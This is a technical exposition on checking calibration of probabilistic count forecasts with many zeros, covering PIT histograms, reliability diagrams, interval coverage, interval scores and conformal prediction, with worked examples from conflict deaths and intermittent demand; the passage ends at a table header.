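Under the ideal forecast, a count of zero gives a $u$ anywhere between 0 and 0.801, and a count of one gives a $u$ between 0.801 and 0.808. *Count-Model Validation and Vector NSI Inference with Public CONUS+ Reactor Spectra* (2026), a physics paper on counts from a neutrino detector, gives a short argument for why $u$ is exactly uniform. Given the count $y$, $u$ is spread evenly over an interval of length $f(y)$, so its density is $1/f(y)$. If the forecast is ideal, $u$ falls in that interval with probability $f(y)$. Multiplying the two gives $u$ an overall density of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.

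*Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, which evaluates forecasts of Ebola cases in Sierra Leone, and the documentation of the software function *pit_histogram_sample* both mistakenly start the formula with $F(y)$ instead of $F(y-1)$. This error would produce values above 1.

Randomisation gives the evaluator one number per period to plot over time or use in a standard test. *Calibration diagnostics for point process models via the probability integral transform* (2013) also recommends mapping the values when the counts come from many places, since errors in different regions can cancel in a histogram. The evaluator can also convert each $u$ to the matching quantile of a normal distribution. To find errors in the tails, *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* recommends plotting these quantiles rather than using a histogram, because a histogram bin averages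 over too many values.

The drawback is that two evaluators with different random numbers get different histograms from the same forecasts. The difference is small when the series has few zeros, but in a series with 80% zeros, four in five PIT values are the random number $v$ multiplied by the forecast probability of zero.

### The non-randomised PIT

Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a version without random numbers. It averages over all the values that $v$ could have taken:

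1. For an observed count $y$ and any point $u$ between 0 and 1, find the probability that the randomised PIT would be at most $u$. It is 0 below the interval, 1 above it, and rises in a straight line inside it:

$$F^{(y)}(u) = \begin{cases} 0, & u \le F(y-1), \\[2pt] \dfrac{u - F(y-1)}{F(y)-F(y-1)}, & F(y-1) \le u \le F(y), \\[6pt] 1, & u \ge F(y). \end{cases}$$

2. Average these functions over the $T$ periods, using each period's own forecast $F_t$ and count $y_t$:

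$$\bar F(u) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t^{(y_t)}(u).$$

3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $J$ equal bins and draw bin $j$ with height $J\,[\bar F(j/J) - \bar F((j-1)/J)]$, which is 1 in every bin if the PIT is uniform.

To see why an ideal forecast gives a flat histogram on average, let $k$ be the count whose interval contains $u$. Counts below $k$ occur with probability $F(k-1)$ and contribute 1. The count $k$ occurs with probability $f(k)$ and contributes $(u-F(k-1))/f(k)$. The expected value is therefore $F(k-1) + u - F(k-1) = u$. The same steps work for any ordered list of possible values, and *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) applies them to ratios.

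Kheifets and Velasco (2017), in *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models*, proved that the non-randomised version is also less noisy. The reduction is large when most counts are zero. For the ideal forecaster of the artificial series, one period's contribution to the estimated share of PIT values below 0.4 has a variance of 0.24 with randomisation and 0.04 without it, so the random draws account for five sixths of the variance. Averaging over many randomisations also reduces the noise, and in the limit gives the non-randomised version.

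Tests based on the non-randomised version have more power because it is less noisy, but their critical values depend on the forecasting model, so standard tables for uniform variables do not apply. Kheifets and Velasco obtain these values by simulating new series from the fitted model, refitting the model to each one and recalculating the test statistic. The confidence bands that some software draws around the histogram bars, such as those in *Probability Integral Transform Based Model Assessment Procedure*, have the same problem because they come from a standard chi-square test of uniformity. For the ideal forecaster here, the first eight bars of a non-randomised histogram vary only about a sixth as much as such bands allow.

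Software also differs in which forecasts it accepts. Paul and Meyer's function in *Non-Randomized Version of the PIT Histogram (for Count Data)* takes any cumulative distribution function, so it works for zero-inflated and hurdle forecasts. Probst and Liboschik's function in *Predictive Model Assessment with a Probability Integral Transform Histogram* takes only Poisson and negative binomial forecasts.

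### Reading the histogram

A U-shaped histogram means too many outcomes fall in the extremes of their forecast distributions, usually because the distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means the distributions are too wide. Czado and colleagues illustrated both with 200 simulated negative binomial counts with a mean of 5 and a variance of 17.5. A Poisson forecast, with variance 5, gives a U shape, and a negative binomial forecast with variance 30 gives a hump.

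A slope in the histogram indicates bias. If forecasts are too high, outcomes fall low in the forecast distributions, so the values of $u$ are small and the histogram slopes down from left to right. If forecasts are too low, it slopes up. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* reverses these directions, so it is safer to work them out from the definition.

These readings assume that each count occupies a small part of the range. The table gives the expected heights of ten bins for the four forecasters of the artificial series.

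| Bin | Ideal | Poisson | Negative binomial | All-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
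| 0.9 to 1 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.54 | 2.79 |

The Poisson histogram is U-shaped, which indicates that the forecast distribution is too narrow. The negative binomial histogram is harder to interpret. Zeros fill the range up to 0.669, the forecast probability of zero, and the histogram's height there is the observed share of zeros divided by the forecast share, $0.801/0.669 = 1.20$. Two thirds of the histogram therefore shows only that zeros are 20% more common than forecast. The gap between 0.669 and 0.802 is the interval for a count of one, which the forecast makes far too likely.

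The forecast's variance is exactly right, but an evaluator who applied the usual rules might read the histogram's raised ends as a U shape and conclude that the forecast is too narrow. The histogram also doesn't show that the forecast's tail is too long, because the last bin combines all counts above three. Within that bin, the height is 2.4 for counts of six and seven and falls below 1 for counts above ten. Gneiting and colleagues advise 10 or 20 bins, which is generally enough for continuous outcomes but too few to separate these counts.

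An unusual first bin is informative when the counts are large. In *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, Held and Meyer (2018) compared several methods using 213 one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza-like illness in Switzerland. Four methods had a distinct peak in the first bin, which Held and Meyer took as some evidence of bias or overly narrow forecast distributions. The ideal forecast could never produce such a peak for the artificial series, because the first eight bins all lie in the interval for zero and must have equal heights in a non-randomised histogram.

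Formal tests of uniformity may have limited power in small samples, as *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals* warns. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes strict checking as so sensitive to slight deviations that it makes models very hard to compare. Both warnings are reasonable because a p-value depends on the number of forecasts as well as the size of the error, so the histogram should accompany it.

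### Dependence over time

Flatness does not depend on the order of the periods, so evaluators also check the PIT values of one-step-ahead forecasts for independence over time. A run of high values would mean that the forecaster failed to learn from the latest outcome. When forecasting $h$ periods ahead, an ideal forecaster can make several forecasts before learning the outcome of the first. If fighting breaks out unexpectedly, all the forecasts issued before the outbreak will be too low. Gneiting and colleagues therefore expect the PIT values of ideal $h$-step forecasts to be independent only when they are at least $h$ periods apart. For forecasts three months ahead, correlation is a fault only between months three or more apart.

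Zeros weaken this check when the PIT is randomised. Suppose a forecaster repeats the long-run distribution every period, with probability $p$ of a zero, while the real series has quiet and violent spells. The average $u$ is $p/2$ in periods with a zero and $(1+p)/2$ in the others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between successive periods in whether the count is zero, and the sizes of the positive counts are unrelated over time, the correlation between successive PIT values is

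$$3p(1-p)\rho.$$

With 80% zeros, the correlation is about half of $\rho$. With 99.6% zeros, it is 1.2% of $\rho$, so even very persistent violence, with $\rho = 0.9$, gives a correlation of 0.011. An evaluator would need more than 30,000 periods to distinguish that from zero.

The random draws cause nearly all of this loss. If the evaluator uses the midpoint of each interval instead, the correlation is close to $\rho$ when almost all counts are zero. The midpoints are not uniform, so the evaluator can use them only to check dependence. Kheifets and Velasco offer a formal alternative that multiplies the non-randomised functions of neighbouring periods, $F_t^{(y_t)}(u_1)$ and $F_{t-1}^{(y_{t-1})}(u_2)$. If the one-step model is correct, the product should average $u_1u_2$.

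### A flat histogram from a forecast that excludes every event

The most serious weakness of the PIT appears when nearly all counts are zero. Suppose 99.6% of the counts are zero and the forecast is always zero. The forecast CDF jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so each period with a zero count contributes equally to all ten bins of the histogram. In the remaining 0.4% of periods, $F(y-1)$ and $F(y)$ are both 1, so each period contributes only to the last bin. The first nine bins have height 0.996, and the last has height $0.996 + 10 \times 0.004 = 1.036$.

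On a histogram, this looks like excellent calibration. A chi-square test on ten bins of randomised values would need about 109,000 forecasts to have an 80% chance of rejecting uniformity at the 5% level. Yet a single death, sale or case refutes the forecast, because the forecast gave it a probability of zero.

A small change makes the histogram perfectly flat. Suppose the forecaster gives zero a probability of 99.6% and a count of one a probability of 0.4%, in a series whose events always involve at least two deaths. The zeros fill the range up to 0.996 at height 1, and the events, which are the other 0.4% of observations, all fall at the right-hand edge. Every bin has height 1, although the forecast gave no probability to any event that occurred.

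Narrower bins help if there are enough forecasts. With 1,000 bins, the last bin under the all-zero forecast has a height of about 5. A simpler precaution is to count the periods in which $F(y-1)$ equals 1, which happens only when the forecast gave the outcome zero probability. But even when a forecast leaves some probability on large counts, everything it predicts about events is confined to the top 0.4% of the axis, so evaluators need to check event forecasts directly.

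### Comparing forecast and observed frequencies

Marginal calibration plots work on the scale of the counts. Gneiting and colleagues average the predictive cumulative distribution functions over all periods, subtract the observed share of outcomes at or below each threshold, and plot the difference. Czado and colleagues adapted this method to counts. For the negative binomial forecaster, the difference is −0.13 at a threshold of zero, −0.01 at one and +0.06 at three, and it stays within 0.01 of zero from seven onwards. The plot shows directly that the forecast has too few zeros and too many small positive counts.

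For the all-zero forecast of the series with 99.6% zeros, the difference at zero is only 0.004, again too small to see. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* recommends the rootogram for counts near zero. This chart compares observed and expected frequencies, usually on a square-root scale that makes rare counts easier to see. In 1,000 periods with 996 zeros and four ones, the observed bars would have heights of 31.6 at zero and 2 at one, while the all-zero forecast would have an expected height of 0 at one.

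Wilson and Einbeck (2021), in *A Graphical Tool for Assessing the Suitability of a Count Regression Model*, add a range of plausible values for how often each count $k$ should occur, based on the forecast probabilities of $k$ in all periods. If the periods are independent, the number of occurrences follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in trials with different probabilities. The plot shows whether the observed number of zeros, ones, twos and so on falls within the central 95% of that distribution.

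In Wilson and Einbeck's simulated example, 500 people report how often they visited the theatre in a year, and some round to a multiple of five. The mean is 7.01 and the variance 7.33, so a Poisson model looks adequate. But 106 people report exactly five visits, while the plausible range under the model is only about 49 to 79. For 20 years of the artificial monthly series, the plausible ranges under the negative binomial forecast are roughly 146 to 175 zeros and 22 to 42 ones. The series has about 192 zeros and two ones on average, so the plot would show both the excess of zeros and the shortage of ones. Under the all-zero forecast, the plausible number of occurrences of any positive count is exactly zero, so the first event falls outside the band.

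When the forecaster fits the model to the same data used to check it, extra zeros lower the estimated mean, which can hide part of the excess. For Poisson models, Wilson and Einbeck therefore combine the ordinary sample mean, weighted two thirds, with an estimate from the positive counts, weighted one third.

Their bands also become too narrow when forecast errors cluster in time, as they do at long horizons. *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Count Time Series* (Weiß, 2017) addresses a similar problem with textbook chi-square tests of a count distribution, which assume independent counts. Marginal checks also cannot show whether the forecaster gave high probabilities to the right periods.

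### Zero or non-zero: the reliability diagram

The evaluator can reduce each forecast to the probability of at least one event, $1-F(0)$, and each outcome to whether any event occurred. A reliability diagram groups periods with similar probabilities and plots the observed frequency of events in each group against the average forecast probability. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal.

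The difficult part of drawing a reliability diagram is grouping the forecasts. If most forecast probabilities are below 5%, ten bins of equal width put most of the forecasts in the lowest bin. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts avoid this, but *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* warns that the diagram can still change a great deal with the choice of bins.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed the CORP method in 2021 to remove the choice. It assumes that a higher forecast probability should never go with a lower frequency of events, and lets the data determine the bins under that constraint. The computation, known as the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, sorts the periods by forecast probability and merges neighbouring groups whenever the observed frequency falls. Suppose eight forecasts and outcomes are as follows, with 1 for an event:

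| Forecast probability | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CORP frequency | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The event at 0.06 precedes two periods without one, so the algorithm merges the three and gives them a frequency of one third. It merges the periods at 0.30 and 0.40 in the same way. Eight periods are far too few to draw conclusions from, and the frequencies of 0 and 1 at the ends show how closely the method follows small samples. With more data, the fitted frequencies also serve as recalibrated probabilities, and the improvement in average score from using them measures the miscalibration.

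When events are few, no choice of bins can make a calibration check precise. A thousand calibrated forecasts of about 0.4% yield four events on average, but observing four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%.

Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, turn the fitted curve into a test by using it to bet against the forecaster. Each bet is based on a calibration curve from earlier periods. If the forecast probability of an event is $p$ and the curve gives $q$, the bettor's capital is multiplied by $q/p$ after an event and by $(1-q)/(1-p)$ otherwise. When $p$ is right, the expected multiplier is $p(q/p) + (1-p)(1-q)/(1-p) = 1$, so the bettor cannot expect to profit. Capital that grows from 1 to 20 is evidence equivalent to a p-value of 0.05.

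Evidence about rare events builds up slowly. If the forecast is 0.4% and the true rate is 0.8%, a bettor who already knew the true rate would need about 1,900 periods, containing about 15 events, to reach 20. Against the all-zero forecast, a single event gives the bettor an infinite payoff, provided the bettor had put any probability on it.

### A PIT for the positive counts

The reliability diagram ignores the size of events, so it needs a companion. For periods with a positive count, the evaluator can replace $F$ with the forecast distribution conditional on the count being positive:

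$$F_{+}(y) = \frac{F(y)-F(0)}{1-F(0)}, \qquad y \ge 1.$$

The randomised or non-randomised PIT then works as before, with $F_+(0)=0$. The rescaling is essential because if the evaluator dropped the zeros but kept the original $F$, every remaining PIT value would lie above $F(0)$, and even an ideal forecast would seem too low.

For the negative binomial forecaster, the heights of the ten bins are about 0.08 in each of the first four, then 0.41, 0.42, 1.12, 1.96, 3.50 and 2.26. The steep rise means that the forecast underestimates the size of events, with an average positive count of 3.0 when the true average is 5.0. The height drops in the last bin because the forecast's tail is too long, which was not visible in the full histogram.

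For the forecaster who gave a count of one a probability of 0.4%, when every event was larger, the last bin now has height 10 and the other nine are empty. For the all-zero forecast, the formula divides zero by zero, because that forecast gives no distribution for the size of an event.

Few observations remain, however. In monthly data with 99.6% zeros, two ten-year series together contain about one positive count on average. Evaluators can pool many countries or products, but errors in opposite directions may then cancel. Even with pooling, the conditional PIT mostly reflects events of ordinary size, so calibration above a high threshold needs separate tests.

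### Calibration tests for counts

Wei and Held proposed tests in 2014 that summarise calibration in one number. If $S_t$ is the penalty from a proper scoring rule in period $t$, the forecast itself implies an expected penalty $E_t$ and a variance $V_t$. Actual penalties far from their expected values are evidence of miscalibration. The program code by Meyer (2015), in *Calibration tests for count data based on proper scoring rules*, contains two statistics:

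$$Z = \frac{\sum_t (S_t - E_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t V_t}}, \qquad Z^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_t \frac{S_t - E_t}{\sqrt{V_t}}.$$

Both $Z$ and $Z^*$ approximately follow a standard normal distribution if the $n$ forecasts are ideal and the penalties are independent. The periods with the most variable penalties dominate $Z$, while $Z^*$ puts all periods on the same scale. *Calibration Tests for Poisson or Negative Binomial Predictions*, in the documentation for the surveillance package, reports a recommendation to use $Z^*$ for low counts. The software covers only Poisson and negative binomial forecasts, but an evaluator can calculate $E_t$ and $V_t$ for a zero-inflated forecast by summing over the possible counts.

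Wei and Held reported sufficient power in their simulations, but power depends heavily on the score and on the kind of error. The documentation has an example with six counts from negative binomial distributions with means from 0.1 to 100. A forecaster who gives the right means but greatly understates the variance gets a p-value of 0.00004. A forecaster who gives a mean of 1 for all six counts gets a p-value of 0.13 with the ranked probability score and 0.70 with the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which uses only the mean and variance of the forecast.

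The negative binomial forecaster of the artificial series is harder to reject, since both its mean and its variance are correct. Its expected Dawid-Sebastiani penalty therefore equals the value the forecast implies, and the test would almost never reject it in 20 years of monthly data. The log-score version would reject it at the 5% level in about 40% of such series, because the forecast implies an average penalty of 1.26 and the true average is 1.11. Comparing the number of zeros with the number forecast would reject it in more than 99%. When zero inflation is the suspected fault, the evaluator should test the zeros first.

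### Recalibrating the forecasts

If a forecaster's errors are stable, past PIT values can help to correct future forecasts. For continuous outcomes, the method passes the forecast through an increasing function $\tau$ from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde F(y) = \tau(F(y)).$$

The best choice of $\tau$ is the cumulative distribution function of the PIT values. For example, if only 5% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% point, $\tau(0.10)$ should be 0.05.

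Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, let the recalibration function $\tau$ change over time, because a fixed correction fits the average error and may be wrong in every individual period. They model $\tau$ with either a two-parameter beta distribution or a flexible spline. After each outcome, they adjust the parameters in the direction that would have most improved the latest log score. They combine five versions that update at different speeds, including one that never changes, weighting each by its recent performance. Another variant uses a neural network to predict the error from the shape of the current forecast.

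In Wu and Griffin's simulations, the spline corrected errors with several peaks that the beta function could not represent, and the neural-network variant had the best log scores when the error switched between regimes. For nine exchange rates and US inflation, recalibration made the PIT values more uniform but improved accuracy mainly where the original forecasts were badly calibrated. In their theory, this happens because the expected improvement in the log score cannot exceed a measure of how far the PIT distribution is from uniform.

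The derivation assumes that forecasts have densities. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* likewise assumes continuous outcomes and strictly increasing distribution functions. Part of the method carries over to counts directly, since $\tau(F(y))$ is still a valid cumulative distribution function, with probabilities

$$\tilde f(y) = \tau(F(y)) - \tau(F(y-1)).$$

For the negative binomial forecaster, a function $\tau$ that maps 0.669 to 0.801, 0.802 to 0.808 and so on restores the true distribution and improves the expected log score by 0.18. Only the values of $\tau$ at these points matter, so its shape between 0 and 0.669 has no effect.

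Estimating $\tau$ from PIT values becomes unreliable when the forecast probability of zero varies. Suppose this probability alternates between 0.6 and 0.9, while the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.95. A single function with $\tau(0.6)=0.8$ and $\tau(0.9)=0.95$ would correct both forecasts. But when the forecast is 0.9, the point 0.6 lies inside the interval for zero, where the PIT values are spread evenly by construction. The share of values below 0.6 in those periods is therefore $0.95 \times 0.6/0.9 = 0.63$. The average over all periods is 0.72, so the estimated function makes only about three fifths of the necessary correction at 0.6. With continuous outcomes, the same procedure would recover $\tau$ exactly. For counts, the forecaster should instead choose $\tau$ to maximise the average of $\log \tilde f(y)$ over past outcomes, which doesn't require PIT values.

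Adapting over time is harder still. Wu and Griffin discount past evidence by 5% each period when they weight the five versions, which gives a memory of roughly 20 periods. In a series with 99.6% zeros, only about one in every 12 or 13 stretches of 20 periods contains an event, so a filter with this memory has almost no events to adapt to. It would need to adapt more slowly or use evidence from many series at once.

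A forecaster could also correct the two parts separately, using the CORP curve for the probability of an event and a function of $F_+$ for its size. Applying $\tau$ cannot repair the all-zero forecast, because its distribution function is already 1 at zero and $\tau(1)=1$, so every recalibrated version still gives an event zero probability.

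## What does interval coverage show for counts with many zeros?

The PIT requires the whole predictive distribution, but many forecasters publish only an interval, such as 0 to 6 sales. An evaluator can check these intervals by counting how often the outcome falls inside them, but the result is easy to misread when many outcomes are zero.

### Central and one-sided intervals

The $\tau$-quantile of a count forecast, $q_\tau$, is the smallest count $y$ with $F(y) \ge \tau$. A central prediction interval at level $1-\alpha$ runs from $q_{\alpha/2}$ to $q_{1-\alpha/2}$, so at the 90% level it should leave out 5% of outcomes on each side. A one-sided upper interval at the same level runs from 0 to $q_{1-\alpha}$. Coverage is the share of outcomes in the interval, including its endpoints, and nominal coverage is the stated level.

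The table gives the four forecasters' central 90% intervals for the artificial series. The last column gives the coverage each interval would have if the forecast were right.

| Forecaster | 90% interval | True coverage | Coverage implied by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 to 6 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Negative binomial | 0 to 5 | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Poisson | 0 to 3 | 85.3% | 98.1% |
| All-zero | 0 only | 80.1% | 100% |

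Even the ideal forecaster's central 90% interval does not have exactly 90% coverage, partly because $F$ rises in jumps. The ideal $F$ is 0.923 at a count of five and 0.952 at six, so no endpoint gives exactly 0.95. The zeros have a larger effect. The 5% quantile is 0 and no count can be lower, so no outcomes fall below the interval, where 5% should. Whenever the forecast probability of zero is at least 5%, the central 90% interval is the same as the one-sided 95% interval, and an ideal forecaster's coverage will be at least 95%.

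An evaluator who expected 90% coverage would rank the negative binomial forecaster above the ideal one, and a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance above both. The normal distribution's interval runs from −2.7 to 4.7 and covers 88.8% of outcomes, but the other 11.2% all lie above it, rather than the intended 5%. The evaluator would rank the forecaster who knows which periods have extra zeros below the ideal one, because that forecaster's intervals cover 98.6% of outcomes.

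Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence against normal intervals in *A performance analysis of prediction intervals for count time series*. In their simulations, normal approximations did considerably worse than intervals from count models. Homburg and colleagues also found that zero inflation clearly affects how prediction intervals perform.

### When the interval contains only zero

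Once the forecast probability of zero reaches 0.95, the 95% quantile is 0 and the central 90% interval contains only 0. The interval is then the same whether the remaining 5% of the probability is on one death or on a thousand. In a series with 99.6% zeros, the ideal forecaster's central intervals contain only zero at every level up to 99.2%. The all-zero forecaster issues the same intervals, so both have 99.6% coverage at these levels and we cannot use it to tell them apart.

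An evaluator could ask for a 99.9% upper bound instead, but outcomes should exceed it only about once in a thousand periods. Issuing forecasts as random draws also limits how extreme a bound can be. Hegre and colleagues chose 90% intervals for the VIEWS contest because their simulations showed that a thousand draws give poor estimates of quantiles outside that range when the distribution is overdispersed.

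Even the 90% interval can depend on a single draw. The VIEWS organisers calculate its endpoints by interpolating linearly between neighbouring draws. If 951 of 1,000 draws are 0 and the rest are 120, the upper endpoint is 0. With 950 zeros it is 6, although the forecast gives that count no probability, and with 949 it is 120.

### Correcting the coverage check

Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, give a definition of calibration that allows outcomes to equal an endpoint. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ it requires

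$$P(Y<L) \le \tfrac{\alpha}{2} \le P(Y \le L), \qquad P(Y>U) \le \tfrac{\alpha}{2} \le P(Y \ge U).$$

The ideal interval passes, because 4.8% of outcomes lie above six and 7.7% are at least six. The negative binomial interval fails, because 7.7% lie above five. The evaluator needs to check each side separately here. The negative binomial interval would pass a combined condition that required only at least 90% coverage with the endpoints and at most 90% without them, since it covers 92.3% with them and 8.7% without. The combined condition excludes very little when so many outcomes equal the lower endpoint.

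An evaluator who has the full forecast can compare observed coverage with the coverage the forecast implies. This removes the ideal forecaster's apparent error, and the gap for the negative binomial forecaster becomes three percentage points. In 20 years of monthly data, its forecasts imply that about 11 counts will fall outside the intervals, but on average about 18 would. A test at the 5% level would detect this difference in only about half of such series, so this check is much weaker than counting the zeros.

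Randomised endpoints restore the nominal level exactly. When an outcome equals $q_\tau$, the evaluator counts it as below the quantile with probability

$$w = \frac{\tau - F(q_\tau-1)}{f(q_\tau)}.$$

For the central 90% interval, this is the same as checking whether the randomised PIT lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Coverage is 90% for the ideal forecaster, 85.7% for the negative binomial, 73.0% for the Poisson and 72.1% for the all-zero forecaster. Like the randomised PIT, the method has the drawback that its results vary with the random numbers.

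A simpler correction gives every tie a weight of one half. Zens and Bijak (2026) used it in *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* for monthly asylum applications in 27 countries, with 100 forecasts per country at each horizon. One month ahead, 90.4% of outcomes fell below the 90% quantile on average. Six months ahead, the figure was 95.0%, which they took as a sign that the model's uncertainty may grow too quickly with the horizon.

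The half weight works when each count has a small probability, but not when zero has a large probability. The ideal forecaster of the artificial series has $q_\tau = 0$ at every level up to 80%. With half weights, its coverage is 40% at both the 5% and 50% levels. The same effect could explain part of the worst result in the asylum study, a coverage of 11% for Hungary at the 1% level. An ideal forecast would produce that figure if 22% of months had no applications and the 1% quantile was always zero. Zens and Bijak mention both the concentration of probability at low counts and the effect of Hungarian policy.

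Checking several levels can make this problem worse if the evaluator averages them without a correction. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* defines coverage deviation as the average of nominal minus observed coverage over several levels. For central intervals from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points, it is −34 percentage points for the ideal forecaster, −33 for the negative binomial, −30 for the all-zero forecaster and −14 for the Poisson. The ideal forecaster's value is furthest from zero because its intervals contain only zero at every level up to 60%, so even the 10% interval covers 80% of outcomes.

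### The interval score

An evaluator also needs to know how wide the intervals are, since a forecaster can achieve high coverage with uselessly wide ones. The interval score combines width and coverage in one penalty. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the width. The other two penalise outcomes below and above the interval in proportion to how far outside they fall. At the 90% level, each unit of distance costs 20. On average, the score is lowest for an interval between the true 5% and 95% quantiles.

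| Forecaster | Score if the count is 0 | Score if the count is 9 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6 | 66 | 7.97 |
| Negative binomial | 5 | 85 | 8.51 |
| Poisson | 3 | 123 | 11.69 |
| All-zero | 0 | 180 | 20.00 |

The ideal forecaster scores worst when the count is zero, which happens in four periods out of five, but it has the best average score because its penalties are smaller when counts are large. The ranking by average score is therefore correct over a long series but unreliable over a short one.

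When the lower endpoint is zero, the second term is always zero and the score depends only on the upper quantile. Evaluators therefore lose nothing by ignoring lower quantiles that are all zero. *fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods of forecasting intermittent demand, which is demand with frequent zeros, and scored only five quantiles, from 50% to 99.5%. One dataset had 5,000 monthly series of demand for Royal Air Force spare parts, and 90% of the monthly values were zero. On these series, seven methods had the same score of 0.316 at the median. At the 99.5% quantile their scores ranged from 0.209 to 0.241, so these methods differed only in the upper tail.

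Once the probability of zero reaches 0.95, the interval score, like coverage, cannot distinguish the ideal forecaster from the all-zero forecaster, because both issue the same 90% interval and receive the same score in every period. The all-zero benchmark in the VIEWS contest had a mean interval score of 1,136.80 for 2018 to 2023, which is 20 times the average number of deaths per country-month.

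Using more levels helps only if some of them reach the tail. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* describes the weighted interval score, which adds the error of the median to the interval scores at several levels, each weighted by $\alpha/2$. With many evenly spaced levels, it approximates the CRPS. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts from many research teams, asked for intervals at eleven levels up to 98%. In a series with 99.6% zeros, the ideal intervals at all eleven levels contain only zero.

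Allen and colleagues split the average interval score into three parts:

$$\text{average score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{discrimination} + \text{miscalibration}.$$

Uncertainty is the score of the best interval that never changes. Discrimination is how much better than this constant interval the true quantiles of the outcomes that follow each issued interval would score. Miscalibration is how much worse the forecaster's own intervals score than those quantiles. In the artificial series, uncertainty is 7.97. The negative binomial forecaster has a miscalibration of 0.54 and a discrimination of 0, because it always issues the same interval. The informed forecaster has a discrimination of 6.17, no miscalibration and an average score of 1.80, even though its coverage was the furthest above 90%.

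The true quantiles are unknown in practice, so Allen and colleagues estimate them by assuming that outcomes tend to be higher when the interval endpoints are higher. The CORP method makes a similar assumption for probabilities.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can use any model, including one that gives only point forecasts, to produce intervals with a coverage guarantee. The forecaster fits the model on one part of the data and calculates its absolute errors on another part, the calibration set. If $c$ is the 90% quantile of those errors, slightly adjusted for the size of the calibration set, the interval for a new point forecast $\hat y$ runs from $\hat y - c$ to $\hat y + c$.

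The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors, so it is at most $c$ with at least 90% probability. But this probability is an average over all cases. If most outcomes are zeros that the model predicts well, their small errors determine $c$, and the interval is too narrow when violence breaks out.

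Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2025), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, address this by calculating a separate error threshold for each range of outcomes:

1. Fit the model on the training data and calculate its errors on the calibration set.
2. Sort the calibration cases into bins by their observed outcome, such as zero, 1–2 deaths and 3–7 deaths.
3. In each bin $b$, find the 90% quantile of the errors, $c_b$.
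4. For a new forecast $\hat y$, keep each count $y$ in bin $b$ for which $|y-\hat y| \le c_b$.
5. Combine the counts kept from all bins.

The resulting set can have gaps. Suppose the thresholds are 1 for zeros, 5 for 1–2 deaths, 4 for 3–7 and 15 for 8–20. A forecast of 0.5 deaths then gives a set containing 0 to 4 and 8 to 15. The forecaster can fill the gap to get a single interval, which covers at least as many outcomes.

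Randahl and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 simulated cases from a log-normal distribution whose location depended on two predictors. This distribution is skewed but has no zeros, so the simulation doesn't test how the method handles them. The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals in each quarter of the outcomes, from lowest to highest.

| Method | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
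|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 99% | 98% | 99% | 64% |
| Bin-conditional, 2 bins | 89% | 91% | 100% | 80% |
| Bin-conditional, 4 bins | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Log-normal model | 82% | 98% | 98% | 82% |

The method equalises coverage between bins but not within them. With two bins, the upper half has the right coverage overall, but its highest quarter has only 80%. Even with six bins, coverage at the very highest values remains well below 90%.

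### The test on conflict deaths

The second test used monthly deaths in state-based conflict by country from 2000 to 2022. About 86.7% of the country-months had no deaths, and the top 1% accounted for nearly 75% of all deaths. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, made point forecasts from 64 predictors, some based on news topics. Randahl and colleagues randomly split the data 1,000 times into 70% for training, 20% for calibration and 10% for testing. They used the version of the method that allows gaps, and their finest binning had seven bins: 0, 1–2, 3–7, 8–20, 21–54, 55–148 and at least 149 deaths.

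| Method | All months | Months without deaths | Months with deaths |
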